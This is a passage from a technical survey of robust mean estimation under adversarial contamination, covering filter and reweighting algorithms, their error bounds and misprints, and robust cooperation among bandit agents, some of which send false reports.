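Outliers closer in are harder to separate because some inliers lie at the same distance. No rule can remove only outliers, so the filter is designed to remove more outliers than inliers. For Gaussian data, it can compare the number of points beyond each distance with the number expected from a Gaussian. If the outliers never exceeded the Gaussian tail by much at any distance, they could add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance. If they add more than that, then beyond some distance the sample must contain, say, four times as many points as the inliers can account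 for. The filter removes the points beyond that distance, at least two thirds of which are outliers.

Diakonikolas and Kane also give a version that relies only on stability, not on a formula for the tail. It keeps the highest ε fraction of the scores and sets the rest to zero. There are at most εn outliers, so the kept scores sum to at least the outliers' original total. Stability limits how much a small group of inliers can contribute to the total, because deleting a group that contributed more would change the variance too much. If ε is small and the excess variance is more than 8r²/ε, inliers account for at most half of the remaining score.

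The algorithm then removes each point with probability proportional to its score. On average it removes at least as many outliers as inliers, so the expected number of missing inliers plus remaining outliers never rises. This total starts at 2εn, because the adversary swapped εn inliers for εn outliers. A standard inequality for such processes implies that the total stays below three times its starting value throughout, with probability at least 2/3. Each round removes the point with the highest score, so the procedure must end.

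Down-weighting avoids randomness. The algorithm reduces each point's weight by a fraction equal to the probability with which the randomized version would delete it, so the outliers lose at least as much weight as the inliers in every round. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this is slower. Down-weighting may need as many as εn rounds, which is 200,000 in the running example. Removing all points above a random cut-off usually took only a handful of rounds on real data with planted outliers.

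The threshold for stopping the filter has to be high enough that the filter doesn't go on to delete mostly good data. Suppose the outliers are only 2 from the true mean along v, so that the variance is 1.14. Nearly 6 percent of the inliers then lie farther from the observed mean than the outliers do, so another round would remove mostly inliers. The remaining outliers shift the mean by 0.1, which is within the error the certificate allows.

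### Faster and simpler algorithms

The slowest step in a filter round is finding the top eigenvector, which requires several passes over the nd numbers in the data (40 billion in the running example). *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) bounds the number of rounds by d times logarithmic factors. If the adversary spreads the outliers over many directions, the filter may have to remove them one direction at a time.

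Dong, Hopkins and Li removed this bottleneck in 2019 with a score that combines many directions at once. It weights each direction in proportion to an exponential of its variance, so all the suspicious directions contribute and the ordinary ones contribute little. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes how the implementation approximates these scores without computing the full matrix exponential. The running time is proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors, so the method takes not much longer than reading the data. According to Oliveira and colleagues, it is still the fastest method of this type, although its error is larger than necessary when the data have more than two bounded moments.

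The filter also adapts to other measures of error. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) extends it to sparse problems, where only errors along directions with few non-zero coordinates count. Instead of computing the top eigenvector, the algorithm searches for a sparse direction with excess variance. The rest of the procedure is much the same.

Another line of work treats the choice of weights as an ordinary optimisation problem: minimise the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, subject to the cap on each weight. The problem isn't convex, because the covariance is measured around the weighted mean, which moves when the weights change. Gradient descent might therefore get stuck at a bad solution. Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi proved in 2020 that it doesn't, at least for small ε. At any point where the descent comes to rest, even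 approximately, the weighted mean is accurate. (The iteratively reweighted mean of Dalalyan and Minasyan, which also alternates between weights and means, belongs to the same family.)

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt later showed that such resting points are close to the best possible solution if ε is below one third, but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. The one-third threshold already appears when all the inliers sit at one point and all the outliers at another, a distance R away. If the outliers hold a share w of the weight, the variance along the line between the two points is w(1 − w)R², so lowering w reduces the variance as long as w is below one half. Because of the cap, w can be at most ε/(1 − ε), which reaches one half when ε is one third. When ε is larger, descent from some weightings reduces the variance by discarding inliers.

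More recently, Oliveira and colleagues gave a single analysis for several of these methods. They start from the excess variance around the true mean, which can't be computed because the true mean is unknown. This function is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The algorithm instead uses a gradient computed around the current weighted mean, which is a good enough substitute below the same threshold of one third. Each step needs only one top eigenvector, and this is enough to reach the optimal error rate when the covariance is known.

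The analysis covers mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent in which the designer chooses how to measure the size of a step. The new variant measures mainly how far the weighted mean moves, and gives less weight to changes in the individual weights. Its error from stopping early shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, rather than the fourth root as in the older variants, so halving that error takes 4 times as many steps instead of 16. However, each step requires solving a quadratic program with n variables, and tuning the method requires knowing the largest variance, which the older variants don't need. All the variants need an upper bound on the corruption fraction.

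The simulations are small, with 500 samples in 5 or 10 dimensions and all outliers at one point, at a distance of 3 from the true mean. Up to ε = 0.3, the four methods came close to the average of the surviving inliers. All four broke down between 0.3 and 0.4, near the theoretical limit. At 0.45 and above, the optimisation succeeded in finding weights that gave the data a lower variance than the clean data had, but low variance no longer guaranteed a good estimate, and the weighted mean was far off.

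### What deletion can hide

On Gaussian data, the error of these algorithms exceeds the best possible by a factor of √log(1/ε), because the adversary can delete samples as well as add them. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the adversary deletes the lowest 5 percent of the samples along a direction v. This raises the mean by 0.11 and lowers the variance, so the adversary can add outliers without raising the variance above 1. If it replaces the deleted samples with points 2.31 above the true mean, the mean has moved by 0.22 in total and the variance along v is exactly 1, as in clean data, so the corruption can't be detected from the covariance matrix. The median along v would limit the error to 0.126, but in 10,000 dimensions the statistician would first have to find v.

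Checking higher moments does not solve the problem, because the adversary can shape the outliers to match the Gaussian's third, fourth and further moments too. The smaller the shift, the more moments the adversary can match, so an algorithm has to examine averages of products of k coordinates for ever larger k. There are roughly d^k of these averages.

This is the idea behind the statistical query lower bound for the factor √log(1/ε), which Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved in 2017. The bound covers both the filter and the gradient methods, since a covariance matrix consists of averages of products of two coordinates. It does not cover algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, but nobody has shown that they help here.

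If the adversary can only add points, an efficient algorithm can reach an error of order ε. Without the deletions, outliers at 2.31 shift the mean by only 0.12 and raise the variance to 1.20. That increase is too small for the ordinary filter to catch, because its threshold allows for excess variance of order ε log(1/ε) and is usually 1.45 at ε = 0.05. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an algorithm from 2018 that handles this smaller excess. While many directions have excess variance of order ε, it uses a more elaborate filter that considers them jointly. Once only a few such directions are left, it takes the ordinary average in all the others and searches the few exhaustively, which takes time exponential only in their number.

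### How the filter performs on data

Diakonikolas and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2017 to test whether the filter was usable. A direct implementation of their theory often removed no outliers because its constants were too conservative, so they made two changes. They measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, and they adjusted the cut-off by trial and error until the filter discarded between half and one and a half times the expected share of outliers. The second change requires a good estimate of ε.

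For the main test they drew Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and 10d/ε² samples, or 100,000 to 400,000 depending on the dimension. They ran everything on a laptop, comparing the filter with the plain average, simple pruning, the geometric median, a method based on random subsamples, and the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala. The benchmark was the average of the inliers alone, which is roughly what a statistician could achieve by identifying every outlier. The filter's error was almost identical to this benchmark in every dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm had the second-smallest error, somewhat larger than the filter's, and the errors of the other four methods grew with the dimension.

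A similar test for covariance matrices used ε = 0.05 and up to 100 dimensions. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 above that of the clean data, while the error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm was 0.1 to 2 above it.

The same paper also used real data, the genomes of 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a rough map of Europe. Adding a small share of artificial points destroyed the map. Pruning did not restore it, but the filter largely did. The filter also removed some of the real data, mostly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and a method that looks for small groups far from the rest cannot tell a small population from contamination.

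The synthetic tests had plenty of data, with 1,000 samples per dimension. Anderson and Phillips studied cases with far fewer, including some with more dimensions than samples. The standard code stops when the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 at ε = 0.1. In clean Gaussian data with fewer than about 11 samples per dimension, sampling noise alone pushes the top eigenvalue above that threshold, and the filter starts to discard good points. Anderson and Phillips corrected the threshold with a term of order √(d/n), which approaches zero as the number of samples per dimension grows.

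With this correction, several robust methods had roughly the same error as the average of the inliers, even with very few samples. The many-direction score of Dong, Hopkins and Li was the most consistent when the inliers were reasonably close to Gaussian. On clean data, none of the methods was much better than the plain average. When the corruption deleted inliers, all of them had a similar error that was hard to avoid. Anderson and Phillips also tried the methods on vectors produced by language and image models, which may not be Gaussian. The corrected versions could improve considerably on the plain average for these vectors too, but less reliably.

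## What does a high-probability error bound promise, and on what conditions?

The guarantee for the randomized filter holds with probability at least 2/3, which is too weak for a bandit algorithm that acts on many estimates. A high-probability error bound lets the user choose the failure probability δ and gives a distance that the error exceeds with probability at most δ. If each of 1,000 estimates has a failure probability of at most 0.00001, all of them stay within their bounds with probability at least 99 percent.

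Dalalyan and Minasyan proved a bound of this kind for their iteratively reweighted mean. The estimator is slower than a filter, but the core of the proof takes only a few lines.

### The iteratively reweighted mean

Suppose that the inliers have identity covariance and that the statistician knows ε. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the geometric median of all the data as the current estimate m.
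2. Give each sample x_i a weight w_i, so that the weights add up to 1 and none is larger than 1/((1 − ε)n). Among all such weights, choose those that make the largest eigenvalue of Σ w_i (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ − I as small as possible, counting negative values as zero.
3. Replace m with the weighted mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

The eigenvalue in step 2 is the excess spread around m in the worst direction. Since m stays fixed while the weights vary, the matrix is linear in the weights and the problem is convex, unlike the one the gradient methods solve. Step 2 is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a constraint on a matrix. The goal is to find the smallest t ≥ 0 such that the spread around m is at most 1 + t in every direction. General-purpose solvers can do this in polynomial time, and an approximate solution is good enough.

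The geometric median is a poor estimate in high dimensions, but outliers cannot move it arbitrarily far. Its root-mean-square error is at most 2√d/(1 − 2ε), which is 25 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

### Why each round shrinks the error

Let s be the distance from m to the true mean. If we ignore sampling noise for now, giving equal weight to all inliers and none to the outliers would produce a spread around m of 1 + s² along the line from m to the true mean and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the excess would be s². The algorithm isn't told which samples are inliers, but these weights satisfy the cap, so the weights it chooses also have an excess of at most s².

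Now let s′ be the error of the new weighted mean. Because of the cap, the outliers have a total weight of at most ω = ε/(1 − ε). The weighted deviations of all samples from the weighted mean sum to zero, so those of the outliers must balance those of the inliers, which add up to (1 − ω)s′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a group with weight ω and that summed deviation contributes at least (1 − ω)²s′²/ω to the variance along the line. The total variance is at most 1 + s², and the inliers account for at least 1 − ω of it, which leaves at most s² + ω for the outliers. Solving for s′ and substituting for ω gives

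s′ ≤ αs + R, where α = √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε).

The remainder R contains everything that doesn't shrink from round to round. Once sampling noise is included, it is of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε).

For ε = 0.1, α = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so each round removes more than 60 percent of the error above R's contribution. With d = 100, this excess error starts at 25 and falls to 0.19 after five rounds and 0.07 after six. Dalalyan and Minasyan stop when it is below ε, so they use six rounds. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with d, and it is also six in the running example, where d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05.

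The argument needs α < 1. The two sides are equal when ε(1 − ε) = (1 − 2ε)², or 5ε² − 5ε + 1 = 0, and the smaller solution is (5 − √5)/10 ≈ 0.28. Close to this threshold the guarantee deteriorates quickly:

| ε | α | Rounds for d = 100 | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε − √(ε(1 − ε))) in the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 36 | 15 |
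| 0.27 | 0.97 | 144 | 62 |

Above the threshold, the formula for the number of rounds gives zero, and the algorithm returns the geometric median. The algorithm's breakdown point is therefore formally one half, the maximum, but at contamination levels between 0.28 and 0.5 it is no more accurate than the geometric median.

### The bound and its misprints

For sub-Gaussian data whose largest variance is 1, the error satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

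‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ A / (1 − 2ε − √(ε(1 − ε))) · ( √((d + log(4/δ))/n) + ε√log(1/ε) ).

The constant A depends only on how heavy the tails are. The denominator is (1 − 2ε)(1 − α). The factor 1 − α appears because each round adds another R, and these remainders sum to at most R/(1 − α).

With n = 1,000, d = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bracket is 0.161 + 0.087 = 0.248. Dividing it by the denominator, 0.68, gives 0.36, which must still be multiplied by A. The failure probability is 4δ, or 4 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent requires δ = 0.0025, which raises the sampling term only from 0.161 to 0.165.

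The theorem has two misprints in the preprint. It bounds the squared distance and gives the probability as at most 1 − 4δ, but the proof in the appendix bounds the distance itself and gives the probability as at least 1 − 4δ. The version that Dalalyan and Minasyan published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2022 corrects the first misprint but not the second, which also appears in the next two theorems. The first misprint matters because, if A were 1, a bound of 0.36 on the squared distance would allow an error of 0.60, and the sampling part of the error would shrink only with the fourth root of n.

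As with stability, the probability is only over the draw of the clean samples, so the bound holds for every possible corruption at once. The algorithm doesn't use δ, so the same estimate satisfies the bound for every permitted δ.

When a high-probability bound fails, it gives no information about the size of the error. Dalalyan and Minasyan therefore also bound the root-mean-square error for Gaussian data. To their knowledge, nobody had previously proved a nearly optimal bound of this type for a robust estimator. Their bound holds under strong contamination, which limits the number of outliers to εn. Such a bound is impossible under Huber contamination, because all the samples are outliers with probability εⁿ, and the error can then be arbitrarily large.

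The bound on the root-mean-square error also has an explicit constant, 10. With the same n, d and ε as before, it guarantees an error of at most 3.3. This is weak, since even the coordinatewise median would typically be off by less than 1 here. The bounds therefore reliably describe how the error scales with n, d, ε and δ, but a bandit algorithm that used the proven constants would have very wide confidence intervals. When contamination is negligible, the constant improves to the best possible value. If ε√log(1/ε) becomes small compared with √(d/n) as n grows, the root-mean-square error approaches that of the ordinary average on clean data.

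### Why log(1/δ) should add to d

The bound adds log(4/δ) to d. Many simpler arguments instead multiply d by log(1/δ), which gives √(d·log(1/δ)/n), a much larger bound when d is large and δ is small.

Bounds in which √log(1/δ) multiplies the whole sampling error typically come from amplifying a weak guarantee. Suppose an estimator is accurate with probability 2/3. To lower the failure probability to δ, one can split the n samples into about log(1/δ) groups, compute an estimate from each, and pick one that lies close to most of the others. Each group then has only about n/log(1/δ) samples, so the sampling error grows by a factor of √log(1/δ).

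The average of clean Gaussian data does better without any splitting. Its error has a typical length of √(d/n), made up of small contributions from all d coordinates. The probability that the length exceeds this by t/√n is at most e^(−t²/2), whatever the dimension. This follows from the Gaussian concentration inequality, which Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy take as the starting point for their work on contaminated Gaussians. Setting the probability equal to δ gives an error of at most

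√(d/n) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n),

which is of the same order as √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

With n = 1,000 and d = 20, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the sampling term from 0.161 to 0.188. With the product form, again using log(4/δ), it would rise from 0.35 to 0.55. In the running example, where d = 10,000, the sampling term at one in a million is still 0.050, while the product form gives 0.195. A bandit algorithm that makes thousands of high-dimensional estimates can therefore use a very small δ with almost no increase in the sampling term, provided that its estimator's error bound has the additive form.

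Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy state the rate with log(1/δ) in a separate term and the effective rank in place of d. They note that Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator attains this rate efficiently if the covariance is known.

### The same rate for heavy-tailed data

If the clean data have heavy tails, the error bound for the ordinary average loses the additive form even without an adversary. Suppose a reward is 316 with probability 1 in 100,000 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 1. The large value appears among 1,000 samples with probability 1 percent, and raises the average by 0.316 when it does. With Gaussian data of the same variance, the error that the average exceeds with probability 1 percent is only about 0.08.

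Statisticians call an error bound with the additive form a sub-Gaussian rate when it holds for data that may have only a finite covariance. Lugosi and Mendelson achieved this rate under strong contamination with a multivariate trimmed mean. That estimator has no known polynomial-time implementation, and they asked whether an efficient method could match its rate. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2021) showed that an efficient method can.

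Their idea is to treat unlucky inliers as extra outliers. In the example, a sample that contains the value 316 is harmless once that value is gone. In general, the number of such rare values rarely gets large, since each additional one makes the event less likely by a roughly constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, except with probability δ, deleting at most a constant times εn + log(1/δ) points from the clean sample leaves a stable set. The statistician can therefore run an ordinary filter with a larger corruption fraction,

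ε′ = C(ε + log(1/δ)/n),

where C is a constant. For distributions with bounded covariance, the corruption term is of order √ε′, which is at most of order √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n). The failure probability thus enters through the corruption term, which doesn't depend on d, and this is why it adds to the sampling error instead of multiplying it.

For identity covariance, the sampling term in this result is √(d log d/n), but it should be √(d/n). With d = 20 and n = 1,000, it is 0.24 instead of 0.14. The paper removes the extra logarithm by preprocessing the data. The statistician divides the samples at random into ε′n buckets, averages each bucket, and runs the filter on the averages. If C is 100, there are at least 100 times as many buckets as outliers, so at most 1 percent of the averages are corrupt. Each bucket contains about 1/ε′ samples, so its average has a standard deviation of about √ε′ in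 each direction, and the filter limits the error from the corrupt buckets to about √ε′.

With this preprocessing, the corruption term stays at √ε even if the inliers are Gaussian, whereas a filter that works on the original samples can achieve ε√log(1/ε) if the covariance is known. Without buckets, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain a corruption term smaller than √ε for data with at least four bounded moments and a covariance that is a multiple of the identity. Their sampling term, however, includes the extra logarithm.

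Oliveira and colleagues removed these losses. Their proof covers any number of moments from two upwards, gives the optimal sampling term without splitting the samples into buckets, and keeps log(1/δ) additive. Their algorithms may remove slightly more than εn samples' worth of weight, plus log(3/δ) for inliers that happen to be extreme. With 50 outliers among 1,000 samples, δ = 0.01 and a 10 percent margin on the outliers, they may remove 61 samples' worth, 55 for the outliers and 6 for the extreme inliers. Unlike the iteratively reweighted mean, these algorithms and those of Diakonikolas and colleagues need δ as an input.

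Both papers leave the constants in the error unspecified. In one dimension, Lee and Valiant found an estimator whose error on clean data with finite variance is optimal, including the constant. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* (2025) shows that this estimator is also robust to adversarial corruption. This robustness could help when a bandit algorithm estimates the reward of each arm separately.

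### When the bound applies

The clean samples have to be independent, and the sample size n must not depend on their values. A bandit algorithm that stops playing an arm as soon as the rewards look bad violates the second condition, so it needs either a fixed schedule or a separate argument that the bound still holds.

The bound holds only if there are at most εn outliers. If each sample is corrupt with probability 0.05, as in Huber contamination, then 1,000 samples contain 50 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. For εn to be at least the actual number of outliers with 99 percent probability, ε must be about 0.067, which raises the corruption term from 0.087 to 0.11. This adjustment was negligible with four million samples, but it matters for the smaller samples common in bandit problems.

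Dalalyan and Minasyan also require n ≥ d ≥ 2. This excludes little of interest when all directions have the same variance, because the sampling term is at least 1 if n is less than d. It is more restrictive for data that vary mainly in a few directions. Their bound on the root-mean-square error avoids this requirement by using the effective rank, but their high-probability bound uses d.

The failure probability can't be arbitrarily small either, since δ must be larger than 4e^(−n). This has no practical effect with 1,000 samples, but with five, δ must exceed 0.027. Since the bound fails with probability up to 4δ, it then guarantees less than 90 percent confidence. Diakonikolas and colleagues need a similar condition, that log(1/δ) be at most a constant times n, and they point out that no estimator for heavy-tailed data can avoid it.

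The algorithm uses ε to cap the weights and set the number of rounds. An upper bound on ε is enough for the guarantee, and there is a version for unknown ε.

### When the covariance is unknown

The algorithm subtracts the known covariance in step 2 to separate excess variance from genuine variance. If the covariance is σ²I with σ unknown, the algorithm can skip this subtraction and the same bound holds, as long as it also stops counting negative values as zero. This works because subtracting σ²I lowers every eigenvalue by the same amount, so it doesn't change which weights are best.

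When the covariance is arbitrary and unknown, the adversary can hide outliers in a direction where the inliers vary little. Suppose the inliers have variance 0.01 along v and 1 in all other directions. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can place the outliers 4.57 from the true mean along v. This shifts the average by 0.23 and raises the variance along v to 1, matching the other directions. A statistician who knows the covariance would notice the hundredfold increase, but one who knows only that the largest variance is 1 would see nothing unusual.

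For this case, Dalalyan and Minasyan minimise the largest eigenvalue of the weighted second-moment matrix without subtracting anything. The corruption term in their bound then grows from ε√log(1/ε) to 3√ε. At ε = 0.05, this is an increase from 0.087 to 0.67. The factor 3 comes from rough estimates in the proof, but the order √ε matches the shift of 0.23 in the example. They knew of no efficient estimator with a better rate.

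An approximate covariance matrix can be enough. Oliveira and colleagues show that if the user supplies a guess, the extra error is of order √(ετ), where τ is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the difference between the guess and the true covariance. Ignoring constants, this error stays below the usual 0.087 at ε = 0.05 if τ is at most 0.15. In a bandit problem, clean data from an earlier period might provide such a guess.

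Estimating the covariance from the contaminated data is harder. Dalalyan and Minasyan suggest updating the estimate in each round with the same weights as the mean, but they leave the analysis to future work. Sum-of-squares methods, which solve very large semidefinite programs, can avoid the √ε term even when the covariance is unknown. But according to Oliveira and colleagues, these methods need a stronger condition on the moments and a number of samples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the number of moments used. This makes them infeasible for d = 10,000.

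### The estimator in simulations

Dalalyan and Minasyan tested the estimator on synthetic Gaussian data in 5 to 20 dimensions, using a general-purpose solver for the semidefinite programs and averaging the results over 50 repetitions.

To look for the breakdown point, they used 500 samples in 5 dimensions and an adversary that exploits the weakness of spectral methods. The adversary finds the direction in which the clean sample has the smallest variance, deletes the samples most closely aligned with it, and puts all the outliers at a single point along it, √5 from the true mean. The error increased sharply at a corruption fraction close to 0.28. Above the threshold, they set the number of rounds to 30 by hand because the formula would have given zero. From this they conjecture that 0.28 is close to the estimator's real limit and not just a limit of the proof. But the limit depends on where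 the outliers are. When they lay far from the inliers, the algorithm gave them zero weight even at higher corruption fractions.

In another test, with 9 dimensions and ε = 0.2, the formula prescribes ten rounds, but the error hardly improved after the first. Dalalyan and Minasyan suggest stopping once the excess variance around the weighted mean is at most ε, which preserves the theoretical guarantees.

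They also compared the estimator with the ordinary average, the coordinatewise median, the geometric median and the average of the inliers alone. One comparison varied ε with 500 samples in 20 dimensions, and the other fixed ε at 0.1 and used between 10 and 1,000 samples in 10 dimensions. The iteratively reweighted mean was nearly as accurate as the average of the inliers and far more accurate than the other three. But the outliers were easy to find. Each of their coordinates was shifted by between 4 and 10, which in 20 dimensions puts them about 33 from the true mean, while the inliers are about 4.5 from it. Discarding distant points would have worked too. The comparisons didn't include that method or the filter, so they give no reason to prefer the iteratively reweighted mean to the faster algorithms.

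## How can a team of bandit learners cooperate when some members lie?

Agents that face the same bandit problem can share the exploration. If 400 agents each play an arm once and pool the results, each learns as much about that arm as it would from playing it 400 times alone. But false reports can mislead the whole team. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022) studied how much of the benefit remains when some agents lie in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*. Their examples are a team of robots, some of which are attacked, and a restaurant site with some spam reviews.

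In this model, M agents communicate only with a central server. They all face the same linear bandit, with K arms, an unknown vector θ and Gaussian reward noise of variance 1. The vectors describing the arms and θ have length at most 1. A fraction α < 1/2 of the agents is adversarial. These agents know everything about the system and may send the server anything in every exchange. The server doesn't know which agents are adversarial, and only the honest agents' regret counts.

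An honest agent could ignore the server and work alone, with regret of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors. In a team of M agents without adversaries, each agent's regret falls to about √(dT/M), which is 20 times smaller when M = 400. Cooperating with possible liars makes sense only if it keeps each honest agent's regret below √(dT).

### One phase of the algorithm

The algorithm is a form of phased elimination. Each phase works as follows:

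1. The server decides how often the team should play each of the remaining arms.
2. It divides these plays equally among the agents.
3. Each agent makes its plays, estimates θ from its own rewards by least squares, and sends the estimate to the server.
4. For every remaining arm, the server computes the reward that each agent's estimate predicts, and takes the median of the M predictions.
5. It drops each arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one, where γ is the confidence width. The next phase aims for twice the precision.

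Step 1 relies on optimal experimental design, a method from statistics for choosing measurements. In a linear bandit, playing one arm also gives information about others, so equal numbers of plays are usually wasteful. If the team makes N plays and devotes a share π(a) of them to arm a, the predicted reward of an arm b has variance

bᵀV⁻¹b / N, where V = Σ π(a) a aᵀ.

The optimal design is the set of shares that minimizes the largest of these variances. A theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that this minimum is d/N, however many arms there are. With 50 arms in 5 dimensions, 10,000 plays give every prediction a standard deviation of at most 0.022, compared with 0.071 if each arm is played 200 times and its rewards are averaged separately. The server instead uses a design that is quick to compute and at most doubles the largest variance.

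In phase ℓ the target precision is ρ = 2^(−ℓ), and the team makes about (d/ρ²) · log(1/δ) plays in total, where δ is the failure probability for one arm in that phase. Suppose there are 50 arms in 5 dimensions, and the whole run may fail with probability 1 percent. In the fourth phase, ρ is 1/16 and the algorithm sets δ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the team needs about 22,400 plays, or about 56 per agent if there are 400 agents.

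The server fixes the number of plays before each phase starts, so this number does not depend on the rewards in that phase. Adversaries can influence which arms remain, but they cannot affect the noise in the honest agents' new rewards. An error bound for independent samples therefore applies in each phase.

### How wide the margin must be

The samples in this problem are the agents' predictions, so there are M of them for each arm. An honest prediction is Gaussian and centred on the arm's true expected reward, with a standard deviation of at most ρ√(2M/log(1/δ)). In the example this is 0.42, so a single agent's prediction is nearly useless. The median of all M predictions is much better. Except with probability δ, its error is at most

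C · (α + √(log(1/δ)/M))

times the standard deviation of one prediction, where C is a constant. Multiplying the two expressions and rounding up gives the width

γ = √2 · C · (1 + α√M) · ρ.

With M = 400 and α = 0.05, α√M is 1, so the width is twice what it would be without adversaries. The rounding replaces log(1/δ) with 1 in the corruption term, which makes that term about four times as large as necessary in this example.

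If the width is too narrow, the server may drop the best arm. For example, with 10,000 agents, α = 0.05, and a standard deviation of 1 for each honest prediction, the median would typically be off by about 0.013 if nobody lied. A width of 0.04 would then look safe, and the server would drop any arm whose median is more than 0.08 below the highest. But the 500 adversaries can report a very low reward for the best arm and a very high one for the second-best arm, which lowers the first median by 0.066 and raises the second by 0.066. If the best arm is 0.03 better, it now appears to be 0.10 worse, and the server drops it. Every later round then adds at least 0.03 to each honest agent's regret, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

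If the width is too large, the learners keep pulling poor arms for longer. They are guaranteed to eliminate an arm that is Δ worse than the best one only once γ falls below Δ/4. Doubling the width therefore delays its elimination by one phase, and each phase takes about four times as many rounds as the one before.

Mitra and colleagues treat C as the same constant for every α below one half, which can't be right when α is close to one half. At α = 0.49, adversaries who all report very low values push the median to about the 2nd percentile of the honest predictions, two standard deviations below the truth. The result is therefore most useful when α is small.

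### From the width to the regret

Suppose that in every phase, each arm's median is within γ of its true expected reward. The best arm's median is then never more than 2γ below the highest median, so the best arm survives. An arm with a gap Δ larger than 4γ has a median more than 2γ below the best arm's, so it is eliminated. Since γ halves from one phase to the next, the arms still in play during a phase are at most 8γ worse than the best.

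An agent plays for about d · log(1/δ)/(Mρ²) rounds in a phase and loses at most 8γ in each. Because γ is proportional to (1 + α√M)ρ, the regret from the phase is of order

(1 + α√M) · d · log(1/δ) / (Mρ).

This doubles with every phase, so the last phase dominates the sum. The last phase has to fit into T rounds, which means that 1/ρ can be no larger than √(MT/(d · log(1/δ))). Substituting this value gives a regret per honest agent of order

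(α + 1/√M) · √(dT),

up to logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes that T is at least Md, which keeps the cost of rounding up the number of plays small.

For M = 400 and α = 0.05, the factor in front of √(dT) is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Ignoring constants, each honest agent has a tenth of the regret it would have alone, compared with a twentieth in a fully honest team. Adding agents has diminishing returns because the α term doesn't shrink, and even with 40,000 agents the factor is 0.055. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm of this kind can avoid a term of order α√T. Beyond about 1/α² agents, which is 400 here, excluding some of the adversaries helps more than recruiting new members.

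The regret grows only with √T even though the adversaries lie in every phase. Each adversary contributes only one of the M predictions, however many rewards it falsifies. As the honest agents gather data, their predictions move closer together, and the median must stay within their range. By contrast, Mitra and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a single learner's regret is at least of order ηT if an attacker can falsify each of its rewards with probability η. With η = 0.05 and a million rounds, that is 50,000, while the team's bound for d = 5 is about 224, both before constants and logarithms.

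The agents also communicate little, since each sends one vector per phase and the number of phases grows only with log(MT).

### Why the server does not estimate θ

It might seem more natural to combine the agents' estimates into one robust estimate of θ and use it to predict every arm's reward. In an appendix, Mitra and colleagues worked out what this would cost with Dalalyan and Minasyan's iteratively reweighted mean. The factor in the regret bound becomes

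α√log(1/α) + √(d/M).

With M = 400, α = 0.05 and d = 100, this is 0.59 instead of 0.10, so most of the benefit of cooperation is gone. The sampling term has grown by a factor of √d = 10.

The estimator's error bound applies to the length of the whole error vector, which includes noise from all d dimensions. To eliminate arms, the server needs only a bound on the error in each arm's prediction. The noise in any one direction is about 1/√M, and making the bound hold for all K arms at once adds only a factor of √log K. The medians for the arms are never combined into a vector, so their errors don't add up as they do in a coordinatewise median.

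The advantage depends on having reasonably few arms. If the arms had to closely cover all directions in d dimensions, K would be exponential in d, so log K would be of order d and the median's sampling term would be no better than the full vector's.

The same appendix considers another method, in which the server takes the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm the team has played and then fits θ to these medians. The bound for this method is also worse by a factor of √d, this time in both terms. (The appendix prints the factor as 1 + α√M, but α + 1/√M follows from its argument.) With the same numbers the factor is 1.0, which is no better than working alone. The errors in the agents' raw averages are independent across arms and partly cancel in the fit. Errors in the medians may not be independent, because the adversaries influence all of them, so the proof has to assume that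 they add up.

These comparisons are between upper bounds, and Mitra and colleagues didn't prove that either alternative performs worse. On clean data, the ordinary average of the agents' vectors has an error of about 1/√M in any fixed direction, even though its total error is √(d/M). A sharper analysis of a robust estimator might show a similarly small error in a fixed direction. If the rewards are a non-linear function of ⟨a, θ⟩, Mitra and colleagues' algorithm estimates a whole vector, and its bound contains the extra √d.

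### When the options change every round

In a contextual bandit, the arms' feature vectors change from round to round, just as a news site has different articles to recommend every day. The best arm changes too, so it no longer makes sense to drop an arm permanently.

Mitra and colleagues handle this case by adapting an algorithm that Peter Auer published in 2002. In each round the server sees K new feature vectors, chooses one arm for the whole team, and receives a reward from every agent. It files past rounds under about ln T levels, where level s has a target precision of 2^(−s)/√M. To choose an arm, it starts at level 1 with all K arms. It fits a separate regression for each agent to the rewards filed at that level, and takes the median of the agents' predictions for each arm. The confidence width is

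(α + 2C√(log(1/δ)/M)) · √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

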